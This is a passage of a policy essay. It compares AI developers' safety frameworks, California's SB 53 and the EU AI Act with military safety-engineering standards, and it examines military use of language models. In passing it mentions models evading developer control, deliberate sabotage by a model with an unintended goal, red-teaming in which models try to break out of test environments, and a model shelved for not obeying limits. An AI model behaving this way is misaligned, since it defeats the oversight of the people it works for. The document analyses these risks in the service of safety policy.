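California's financial threshold is 100 times the military's, and OpenAI's is at least 20,000 times the military's. Anthropic gives examples instead of figures, including "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It explicitly declines to use SB 53's definition in its main policy and addresses the law in separate compliance documents.

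OpenAI's account of the Californian threshold is also slightly narrower than the statute. In its governance framework, OpenAI mentions risks of "greater than 50 fatalities", but the statute also covers serious injuries. An explosion that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statutory number but not OpenAI's. The company gives the figure as an example of the risks it includes, so the difference may just be loose drafting.

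The comparison is less damning than it looks because these numbers are used for different purposes. A military programme uses "Catastrophic" to sort the hazards it manages, which include less severe ones, while OpenAI uses "severe harm" to decide which risks its framework covers at all. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. This is reasonable for a small team, which would have less time to look for risks such as a pandemic if it also had to handle minor errors.

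The high bar works less well for harm that is spread out, and unreliable software often does harm this way, by making the same small error in many places. Suppose a model's bad advice contributed to one death in each of 3,000 hospitals. A safety engineer using the military scale would put each death in the top category. No single incident would pass SB 53's threshold of 50 victims. The total would pass OpenAI's threshold, but medical advice is not one of the categories OpenAI tracks.

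### Which military uses do the laws exclude?

Under SB 53, a risk of many deaths counts as catastrophic only if it involves the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from several sources, including lawful activity of the federal government.

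Because of that exclusion, a developer writing its framework to satisfy SB 53 doesn't have to consider what happens when American forces use its model lawfully. But a developer that sells to the Pentagon must still publish a framework covering the same model's other risks. The exclusion doesn't cover illegal operations or anything a foreign army does. California had little choice but to include it, because a state has very limited power to regulate what the federal government does.

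The European exclusion is broader. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that any kind of organisation sells, deploys or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The usual justification is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act still covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes, and military systems later put to civilian use.

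The Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate from its rules for finished systems, so a developer with civilian customers in Europe appears to keep those duties even if an army also buys the model. The code of practice that explains the duties is closer to engineering safety than any of the companies' thresholds. It lists a tendency to hallucinate and unreliable performance among the model traits that developers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. But the code is concerned here with risks to society as a whole, and the European rules for finished systems don't apply once an integrator has built the model into a purely military system.

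### A building with the wrong label

Suppose an intelligence unit uses a general-purpose model to summarise forty reports about a town. One report describes a school that militia fighters used as a barracks until March. According to a later report, the pupils have returned. The model's summary labels the building a barracks. An officer who reads only the summary adds it to a list of targets, a commander approves the strike, and twelve civilians die.

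Safety frameworks classify models before release, not accidents afterwards, so the fair test is whether a developer that foresaw this failure would have had to act on it. OpenAI's framework would not have required action. Summarising reports is not a tracked capability, and the failure falls outside the research categories because the model neither acted alone for long nor undermined a safeguard. Google DeepMind's closest level is harmful manipulation, since the summary changed what an officer believed in a high-stakes setting. But that level requires a capability to change people's beliefs systematically, and this was one misreading. Meta's scenarios don't cover the failure, and neither does xAI's limit on lying, since the model did not lie.

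Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering this case. Its sabotage threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic expects may one day include government. But the threshold applies to a system that could commit sabotage and so make a global catastrophe more likely. The policy would at least be relevant if a model had learned an unintended goal and mislabelled the school on purpose, but not if it did so by mistake, even with the same twelve victims.

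SB 53 doesn't cover this strike. The twelve casualties fall below the law's threshold of fifty. Even with sixty casualties, the law wouldn't apply, because the model didn't help with CBRN weapons or evade anyone's control, and a commander approved the strike, so the model didn't act without human oversight. The federal exclusion would also apply if the strike was a lawful American operation. The European rules for AI systems exclude the unit's software if its use is purely military.

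A safety engineer applying MIL-STD-882E would first rate the severity, which the deaths make Catastrophic if the event counts as a mishap. It probably does, because nobody intended to kill schoolchildren, though a lawyer could object that the commander did intend to destroy that building. The engineer would then assess how much control the software had. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent checks behind it, belongs in the third of the standard's five control categories. For software in that category with Catastrophic severity, the standard requires the programme to analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and to do in-depth safety testing. If the checks were weak, the software could belong in a higher-control category, and the engineers would have to analyse the code too.

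To place the hazard in the risk matrix, the engineer also needs a probability. Suppose that the model mislabels one building in 500 and that the unit's checks miss one in 20 of those errors. A wrongful strike then has a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each building, which sounds Remote. But the standard counts probability over the life of the system, and if the unit assesses 2,000 buildings, the probability of at least one wrongful strike is

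$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

That is above 1 in 10, so the mishap is Frequent and the risk is High. To make the mishap Remote, the unit would have to reduce the probability for each building to about 1 in 2 million, and the risk would still be Serious. The numbers are invented, and no developer could supply the real ones, because they depend on the unit's reports and on how carefully its officers check. But the standard requires someone to find them, and then requires a named official to accept or refuse the risk.

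### Where developers deal with ordinary mistakes

Developers do pay attention to errors, and they sometimes treat them as a matter of safety. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the report published with the model in August 2025, lists hallucinations among the safety challenges that the company had observed. In tests on questions typical of ChatGPT's users, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, o3. Anthropic's recent system cards also include tests of whether a model admits that it doesn't know an obscure fact or invents an answer.

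These figures could mainly help an army decide which of two models to try first. They don't show how often either would misread the army's intelligence reports, which may be fragmentary, contradictory and full of abbreviations. The companies also don't publish an error rate above which they would refuse to release a model, though they may apply one privately. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that an unreliable model can fail an internal review. But that model failed to obey limits, which is much closer to loss of control than misreading a report is.

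Usage policies, the rules that customers accept, cover some high-risk uses. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including national security, medicine, credit and law enforcement. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review the model's output in consumer products for fields such as law, healthcare and insurance. Anthropic says it addresses concerns other than catastrophe in its usage policy. Contracts with armed forces can set different terms from these public rules.

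OpenAI's rule would have changed nothing in the case of the school. An officer and a commander both reviewed the decision, which satisfies the rule, but neither had read the forty reports. A requirement for human review makes the customer responsible for catching the model's errors, without any indication of how many to expect.

### How good are the frameworks at what they cover?

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI when they wrote the study, assessed all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they published a score on every criterion, along with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

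They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The companies could therefore triple the median score just by copying one another. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because other industries worked out long ago how to organise it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. A company that copied its best competitors would score lowest on analysis, where it would still fall well short of the benchmark.

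Most of the frameworks also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Companies choose categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks in advance, and rarely describe a process for finding others. A developer with such a process might have found the mislabelled school. The plans for loss of control were also thin. The criteria called for safeguards, but most companies described research they hoped to do.

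The study has several limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They checked whether commitments were present without assessing their quality, and the scoring required subjective judgement. The criteria came from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, so a company with a different idea of good risk management could dispute them. The results are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later and OpenAI has since published its governance framework. Above all, the study takes the frameworks' focus on catastrophe as given, so a company could raise its score a lot without promising anything about the accuracy of its models' summaries.

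A safety engineer would be most troubled by how the frameworks handle risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state it as a probability together with a severity, and all twelve scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI does better than most on severity because it specifies thousands of deaths, but it doesn't say how likely those deaths would have to be before it withheld a model.

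## Does the new meaning weaken engineering methods?

Khlaaf and West argue that because developers do not say how much risk they will tolerate, they can use established engineering terms for weaker methods, and armed forces may then accept systems that a proper assessment would reject.

### The argument and its premises

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The public, through its institutions, should decide how much risk to accept from a technology.
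2. Nobody has made that decision for AI.
3. Developers have filled the gap with limits they chose themselves.
4. Developers describe their work in terms such as "safety case", which suggest a rigour that the work lacks.
5. Officials may therefore approve AI systems that are unfit for defence.

The idea that the public should decide which risks to accept comes from Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project before he turned to nuclear power. He approved of President Truman's decision to use atomic bombs against Japan, according to Khlaaf and West, but he held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with estimating the risk. What people will accept depends on how they value harm, and they don't simply add it up. One person disabled for a year may seem a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. Starr thought that autocratic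 governments and armies give too much weight to losses to society as a whole, whereas democracies also consider what each individual suffers. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts make the decision themselves.

The nuclear precedent is more complicated than this suggests. Starr, an engineer, proposed a limit himself, though only as a recommendation. The first full-scale American nuclear power station started up in 1957, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986. For almost thirty years the government licensed reactors without an agreed figure for tolerable deaths. It could do so because regulators had rules on matters such as cooling and containment, and could refuse a licence. General-purpose AI has neither an agreed figure nor such a regulator. Khlaaf and West accept that agreeing on thresholds can take decades, so it matters a great deal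 who has the power to refuse approval in the meantime.

AI has some thresholds but lacks others. California's SB 53 specifies how many victims make a catastrophe, but not how probable the catastrophe must be. The American defence standard MIL-STD-882E already covers bought-in software, so a programme can classify a risk as High without waiting for a national debate about AI. Khlaaf and West want the armed forces to keep such standards, even though these leave the final decision to officials rather than the public.

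Developers have set limits of their own, such as OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths, but they have also begun asking others to set limits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argued that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

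OpenAI would base those limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Even from a verified figure, the public couldn't tell how many people a model might harm. A company that chooses the unit of measurement also keeps much of its influence over the limit.

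The premise about misleading terms is the most specific to Khlaaf and West. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, describes these policies as protocols for keeping risks "at an acceptable level". An engineer would expect that phrase to come with a stated level and the name of whoever accepted it. Khlaaf and West think a military buyer may expect the same, and they develop the point by discussing safety cases, red-teaming and capability evaluations.

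### Safety cases

At the chemical plant described earlier, the tolerable rate of explosions was set before the safety case was made. Google DeepMind's framework appears to reverse this order. Khlaaf and West quote its reference to "a robustness target set based on a safety case" and object that a safety case should show that a system meets a target, not be used to set the target.

A more charitable reading is that DeepMind means a requirement for one safeguard, derived from an analysis of the whole system. The plant's engineers also derived a target this way, using the tolerable rate of explosions to work out how often the valve could fail. But this works only if someone has first set an overall limit, and DeepMind's framework doesn't state a tolerable probability of severe harm.

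Khlaaf and West also object to DeepMind treating the safety case as a mitigation. The work behind the document, rather than the document itself, makes an explosion less likely. One example is a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each flow were too high, too low or reversed. AI developers tend to replace such studies with red-teaming.

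The claims are vague too. Developers propose to argue that a model won't autonomously try to undermine their safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and West point out that the frameworks don't define "autonomously", "undermine" or "catastrophe", and don't specify how often a model could break the rule before the case failed. The plant's owners couldn't do this, because an inspector could compare the number of explosions with the limit. The main loss from the looser meaning is that nobody else can show that a case has failed if the developer writes the claim, chooses what would count against it and judges the evidence.

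### Red-teaming

Red-teaming began as a military and security practice. Khlaaf and West explain that in cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether its staff can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means probing a model for harmful answers so that the developer can improve its safeguards.

If testers get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent and the developer blocks that answer, the developer has fixed a real weakness. But the exercise doesn't show whether the developer's staff would notice a customer asking the same question, or how many such answers would get through in a million attempts. Khlaaf and West cite research in which safeguards based on red-teaming proved brittle.

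They think developers really wanted what test engineers call boundary testing or stress testing, which uses extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown failures. For software that recognises vehicles, such inputs might be photographs taken through smoke or photographs of lorries under camouflage nets. To say whether the software had passed, the engineers would also need a requirement, such as how many lorries it must recognise through smoke.

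The charge of revisionism is weaker here, since developers took this word from security rather than safety engineering. Some have also returned to something like its original meaning. In its November overview, OpenAI described assigning teams of its strongest models to try to reach the live internet, break out of their test environments and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a staged attack on an organisation's own defences, though it tests containment rather than whether the model gives correct answers.

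### Capability evaluations

The new meaning weakens engineering methods most where developers and governments test a model's general abilities instead of its performance in a stated use. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against requirements for that type of aircraft. Regulators don't certify vehicles in general, because a helicopter and an airliner face different hazards. Similarly, a high score on puzzles gives an army little evidence that a model can translate an intercepted phone call.

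They add that military software is often a chain in which errors accumulate. Suppose one program transcribes a call, another translates it and a third uses the translation to suggest a target. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time, so about one suggestion in seven rests on a mistake. Someone who tests each program separately might still be satisfied with all of them. The errors may not be independent, since a badly transcribed name will probably cause a translation error as well, so only a test of the whole chain can give the real figure.

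Developers have run into a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. The safeguards worked in the sense that OpenAI caught the failures and stopped, but it caught them by watching the model at work. Armed forces insist on trials under realistic conditions because earlier tests can miss such failures.

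Capability evaluations are still a sensible way to find out whether a model could help with a weapon, because the developer wants to know the worst that any user could do with it. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be valuable when researchers adapt them to systematic safety thinking. In 2022 Khlaaf and four co-authors published a hazard analysis for models that write code. She objects to using a general score as evidence that a model is fit for a particular job.

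### Safety as "hand-wringing"

Khlaaf and West also argue that the new meaning has made safety easier to dismiss. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", not "by hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They think Vance could treat safety as an obstacle to reliability only because developers had associated the word with speculation about machines' intentions.

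The speech gives them some support. Vance began by saying that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, which he described as the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, so he was clearly thinking of the Bletchley summit and not of engineering safety. But he also attacked regulation in general, and politicians complained about safety rules long before anyone worried about superintelligence. He might have given much the same speech if "AI safety" had meant only error rates, as engineers use the term, though he would have found it harder to praise reliability and dismiss safety in the same passage.

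### Can a model have an integrity level?

Khlaaf and West list the four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a protective function to show what a proper threshold looks like. They also write that armed forces have deployed AI that performs "far below" accepted thresholds. They never directly compare a model's accuracy with the levels, but a reader easily could, because their table gives each level as a percentage. SIL 2 is listed as 99% to 99.9%, so a model that is right 99.2% of the time might seem to qualify.

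The new meaning may not weaken engineering methods at all. Suppose an army uses a model to check proposed targets and stop strikes on protected sites such as schools and hospitals, and tests it on 1,000 proposed targets, 20 of which are protected.

| | Protected sites caught | Protected sites missed | Other targets stopped by mistake | Overall accuracy | Failures on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
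| Model A | 12 | 8 | 0 | 99.2% | 40% |
| Model B | 20 | 0 | 300 | 70% | None seen |

An integrity level depends on how often protection fails when someone needs it. The army needs it only for the 20 protected sites, and Model A misses eight of them. That is a 40% failure rate, four times the highest that SIL 1 allows. Model B is much less accurate overall, but its mistakes are false alarms. These waste time and may lead the army to pass up legitimate targets, but they don't endanger a school.

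The test doesn't qualify Model B for an integrity level either. After 20 successes in a row, the army can be 95% confident only that the model misses fewer than about 14% of protected sites. To claim even SIL 1 with the same confidence, the army would need 29 successes in a row, and to claim SIL 2 it would need 299. The test sites would also have to resemble those the model will encounter in the field.

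The comparison makes sense only when a model acts as a safeguard and the tester counts dangerous failures separately. A model that proposes targets or summarises reports isn't a safeguard, and its errors may create the demands that another safeguard has to meet. IEC 61508 also uses a different scale, dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use. And because software errors aren't random, the standard relies heavily on records of how engineers specified, built and checked a program. An army would struggle to produce those records for a model that learned its behaviour from billions of examples.

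Feakins and colleagues instead compare integrity levels to the developers' own thresholds, such as DeepMind's critical capability levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Both require stronger protection as the danger increases. But integrity levels usually come from an industry standard, and SIL 3 limits how often the protection may fail. Feakins and colleagues would like equivalent standards for AI, although they note that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

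Khlaaf and West rule out judging AI by whether it makes fewer mistakes than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They have a point, since ten analysts will tend to make different mistakes, whereas ten copies of one model may all mislabel the same hospital. But the people who already choose targets also make fatal errors, so an army that ignored the human error rate altogether could end up keeping the more dangerous method.

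### Have the altered terms led to any approval?

Khlaaf and West write that altered terms "can mislead duty holders", the defence term for people responsible for managing a risk, and "can lead to approval" of systems that only appear safe. When the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf is chief AI scientist, announced the paper, it made the stronger claim that industry-led AI safety efforts "are weakening long-established safety protocols". The paper supports the weaker claim that altered terms can mislead people, but it doesn't identify an official who approved a system after mistaking a developer's framework for a military safety case.

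Khlaaf and West's closest evidence that the new meaning misled the Pentagon is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to evaluate generative AI. They say it adopted a capability-evaluation approach instead of building on traditional defence practice, and that its work ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This shows that the Pentagon wanted to move fast, but not that it misunderstood the terms. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, evidently wasn't misled, since Khlaaf and West quote her as saying that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

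Their other evidence comes from Gaza, where Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models were known to perform poorly in Arabic. The forces also used the targeting systems Gospel and Lavender. If the reports that Khlaaf and West cite are right, these systems contributed to many civilian deaths. But Israel was already using Gospel in 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. The pressure to find targets quickly explains its adoption, whatever vocabulary developers used. Khlaaf and West themselves stress another pressure toward adoption, the perceived arms race with China.

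There is better evidence that the altered terms confuse researchers. Feakins and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both of which governments helped to produce, took their definitions of a safety case from AI researchers' papers. They also found a 2025 paper on testing models which stated that British defence standards require evaluations only to confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". The Ministry of Defence has no such requirement, and engineers keep reassessing a system until it leaves service. Feakins and colleagues aren't sure whether the mistake came from misreading the engineering literature or the AI literature, but they treat it as an example of what such misunderstandings lead to.

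A similar mistake by a duty holder could be dangerous. Engineers following MIL-STD-882E count missing evidence as risk, but an official who sees "safety case" in a supplier's documents might conclude that no evidence is missing. Outsiders would find it hard to discover such a mistake, because companies keep their development secret and armed forces classify their use of AI. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that no such mistake has happened.

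Traditional terms don't prevent hollow approvals either. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a traditional safety case, but it missed a serious fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Feakins and colleagues cite his review in their warning about "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes.

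### Better safety cases

Khlaaf and West aim their criticisms partly at *Safety Cases* (2024) by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, which proposed that developers justify releasing advanced AI in this way. Developers could make four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen specific arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. Those based on monitoring, testbeds and reasoning that a model writes out in words scored highest, but none got full marks.

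Clymer and colleagues answer some of this criticism by referring to a particular setting and defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. They start from an outcome to avoid and then argue that the system is unlikely to cause it, which is the right order. But they decide how bad the outcome must be without involving the public in deciding how much risk to accept. The argument that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe also depends on capability evaluations, and it doesn't show that the system will avoid ordinary mistakes, since a model too weak to plan an attack may also be too weak to read a map.

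In March 2025, Habli and colleagues at York published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* ("BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). They keep the engineers' focus on a whole system in its context, and treat the new hazards of frontier models as one part of a wider case. This answers the objection that AI safety cases ignore where a system is used. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that the BIG argument makes general safety arguments easier to verify, but they complain that it offers no concrete risk thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable.

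The critics' complaint about thresholds conflicts with their own principle that engineers shouldn't decide how much risk the public accepts. By that principle, engineers who write about method are right to leave the threshold unspecified. The charge about advisers more clearly fits Clymer and colleagues, who propose relying on advisers for very powerful systems.

Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, focus on when developers make their safety case. In the AI literature, a developer usually builds a model, tests it, and then argues for its release because the tests found nothing too alarming. Passing tests isn't enough to make an aircraft engine safe. Engineers reduce its dangers through years of design decisions, which they record in a safety case that continues until the engine is retired. Feakins and colleagues also object to a published template that rests the claim that a model poses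 no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on test results. The template needs to explain why a model that fails to carry out such attacks in tests would also fail outside them.

Their alternative restores much of the engineering method, including hazard logs, which track the dangers developers still have to deal with. They insist less on numbers than Khlaaf and West do, accepting qualitative arguments and doubting that many quantitative methods will work for frontier AI. They also admit that specific safety requirements are very hard to derive when the industry has so few agreed standards. Their method therefore addresses the criticism about hazard analysis, but not the demand for a publicly agreed threshold.

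OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 move safety cases into development. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. Another staff member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically.

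Requiring dissent is a good defence against the complacency that Haddon-Cave found, and the early timing partly answers Feakins and colleagues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, so a careful reader is unlikely to mistake them for the traditional kind. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the plan would be enough but thought it would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to each new stage.

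However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the published accounts don't specify a level of risk at which they must use it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company. An army with a model's complete training records would still have to write its own case for using that model to read intelligence reports.

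According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could supply some of the standards that Feakins and colleagues find missing. The three companies could also use it to decide jointly how much risk is acceptable, a decision that Khlaaf and West object to companies making individually.

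## Have developers treated military reliability as outside safety?

Khlaaf and West's charge that developers left military reliability outside safety contains three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Developers have said that reliability in military use is not a safety matter. Only a statement by a company or one of its executives would prove this.
- Developers' safety processes don't deal with reliability in military use. The evidence would be a gap in their policies, announcements and contracts.
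- Officials or the public have treated those processes as proof that a model is fit for military use. To show this, someone would have to find an approval, a purchasing file or a survey in which people gave the developer's safety work as their reason.

No developer appears to have said publicly that military reliability falls outside safety. Developers' safety work does leave a gap in covering it, though one contract partly fills that gap. There is little evidence that officials relied on this safety work, and in 2026 the Pentagon broke with a developer that had called its own models too unreliable for one kind of weapon.

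### Announcements of defence work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned customers from activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company then removed those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and hoped to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. None of his reasons concerned how well the models worked.

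Khlaaf, who then worked for the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She expected biased and inaccurate models to make military operations less precise and to increase civilian casualties. The old policy had avoided that problem, at least on paper, by banning all military use, so OpenAI didn't need to specify how accurate its models must be in war. OpenAI dropped the general ban without adding an accuracy requirement.

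In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with the American weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Anduril's chief executive promised tools for "faster, more accurate decisions" in the press release, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (ASDNews, 2024). The companies called their commitment to "AI safety and ethics" a cornerstone of the partnership. They mentioned oversight and "technically-informed protocols", but did not say how accurate the tools would have to be or who would test them.

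Google dropped its own restrictions in 2025. The restrictions had ruled out surveillance and technology whose main purpose was to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In its new principles, Google promises testing and monitoring to limit unintended harm, but sets no standard for military use.

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) praised the companies for pioneering work on the benefits and risks of frontier AI and presented the awards as proof that the Pentagon could buy technology quickly, but didn't mention testing or reliability.

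Anthropic said more about reliability in its own announcement, writing that it builds systems to be "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" because these qualities are essential in government, where decisions affect millions of people. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers consider reliability someone else's concern. But Anthropic also wrote that its "rigorous safety testing", governance work and usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". Claude was already part of military work on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Anthropic praised how quickly Claude processed complex data but gave no error rates for that work.

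A reporter then asked how anyone had checked the models before the awards. A defence official replied that the Pentagon would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping and was using "risk management practices", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the official should simply have said the department would work with the companies on test and evaluation.

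OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't respond to the reporter. An Anthropic official didn't describe any testing with or for the Pentagon, but again cited "rigorous safety testing", along with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and high rankings on public leaderboards. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not how often its product fails. The official also described Claude as the model least likely to hallucinate, citing the MASK test. But MASK, which xAI uses for its limit on lying, measures honesty, so it doesn't count sincere mistakes such as misreading an intercepted message.

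This exchange is the best example of a developer answering a question about fitness for military use by pointing to its general safety work. It doesn't show that the Pentagon accepted the answer.

### "Simply not reliable enough"

*The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions on military use when it awarded the July 2025 contract. In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy memorandum directed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

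Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He did not object to military work in general. He said Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and he called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. He thought that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no person involved, might also prove critical to national defence.

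Amodei objected to supplying AI for autonomous weapons now because "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". He wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also argued that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be trusted to exercise the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. This second objection would remain even if the models made fewer mistakes.

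He repeated the point the next day in a television interview, part of which WBUR broadcast in *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026). He said AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that developers have not solved "in a purely technical way". In *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, Shah (2026) reports that a person close to the company described its position as a "product safety judgment". The person said that because models behave unpredictably in new situations, using them to choose targets could lead to friendly fire, a failed mission or unintended escalation.

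A safety engineer could have made much of this argument. Amodei named a use, identified who could get hurt, and accepted using the same models for other work. In 2016, he and his co-authors had already listed coping with unfamiliar conditions as one of five problems in "AI safety." He was also risking a $200 million contract. For Anthropic, at least, this contradicts the claim that developers have said reliability in military use isn't a safety matter.

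The surveillance exception is different because more accurate software would make surveillance a bigger problem. Amodei's objection was that powerful AI can assemble scattered public records into a picture of anyone's life, which the law has not caught up with.

### How far does Anthropic's objection reach?

Amodei based his refusal on Anthropic's contracts, which he said had never included either use. He didn't cite the Responsible Scaling Policy, and none of that policy's thresholds depends on how often a model picks the wrong target. Anthropic also enforced the two limits through safeguards built into Claude, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*. So Anthropic treated unreliability in war as a danger but dealt with it outside its main safety policy.

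A contract isn't necessarily weaker than a policy, because it also binds the customer, while Anthropic can rewrite its scaling policy by itself. But the scaling policy describes what would lead Anthropic to change its safeguards, whereas Amodei gave no error rate or test that would make Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons, although his word "today" implies that a future model might be. Her Campus' *Automized Killings* quotes a later statement in which he said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. Because the exceptions rule out entire kinds of use, they don't help an army choose between a good targeting system and a bad one.

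More importantly, the objection doesn't cover software that advises people. In the same statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, and offered to keep supplying the models for as long as the Pentagon needed them. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, military staff used Claude mostly to sort large amounts of intelligence, and reached it through Palantir's tools, including the battlefield management system Maven. In March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran for purposes including "target identification", according to The Intercept.

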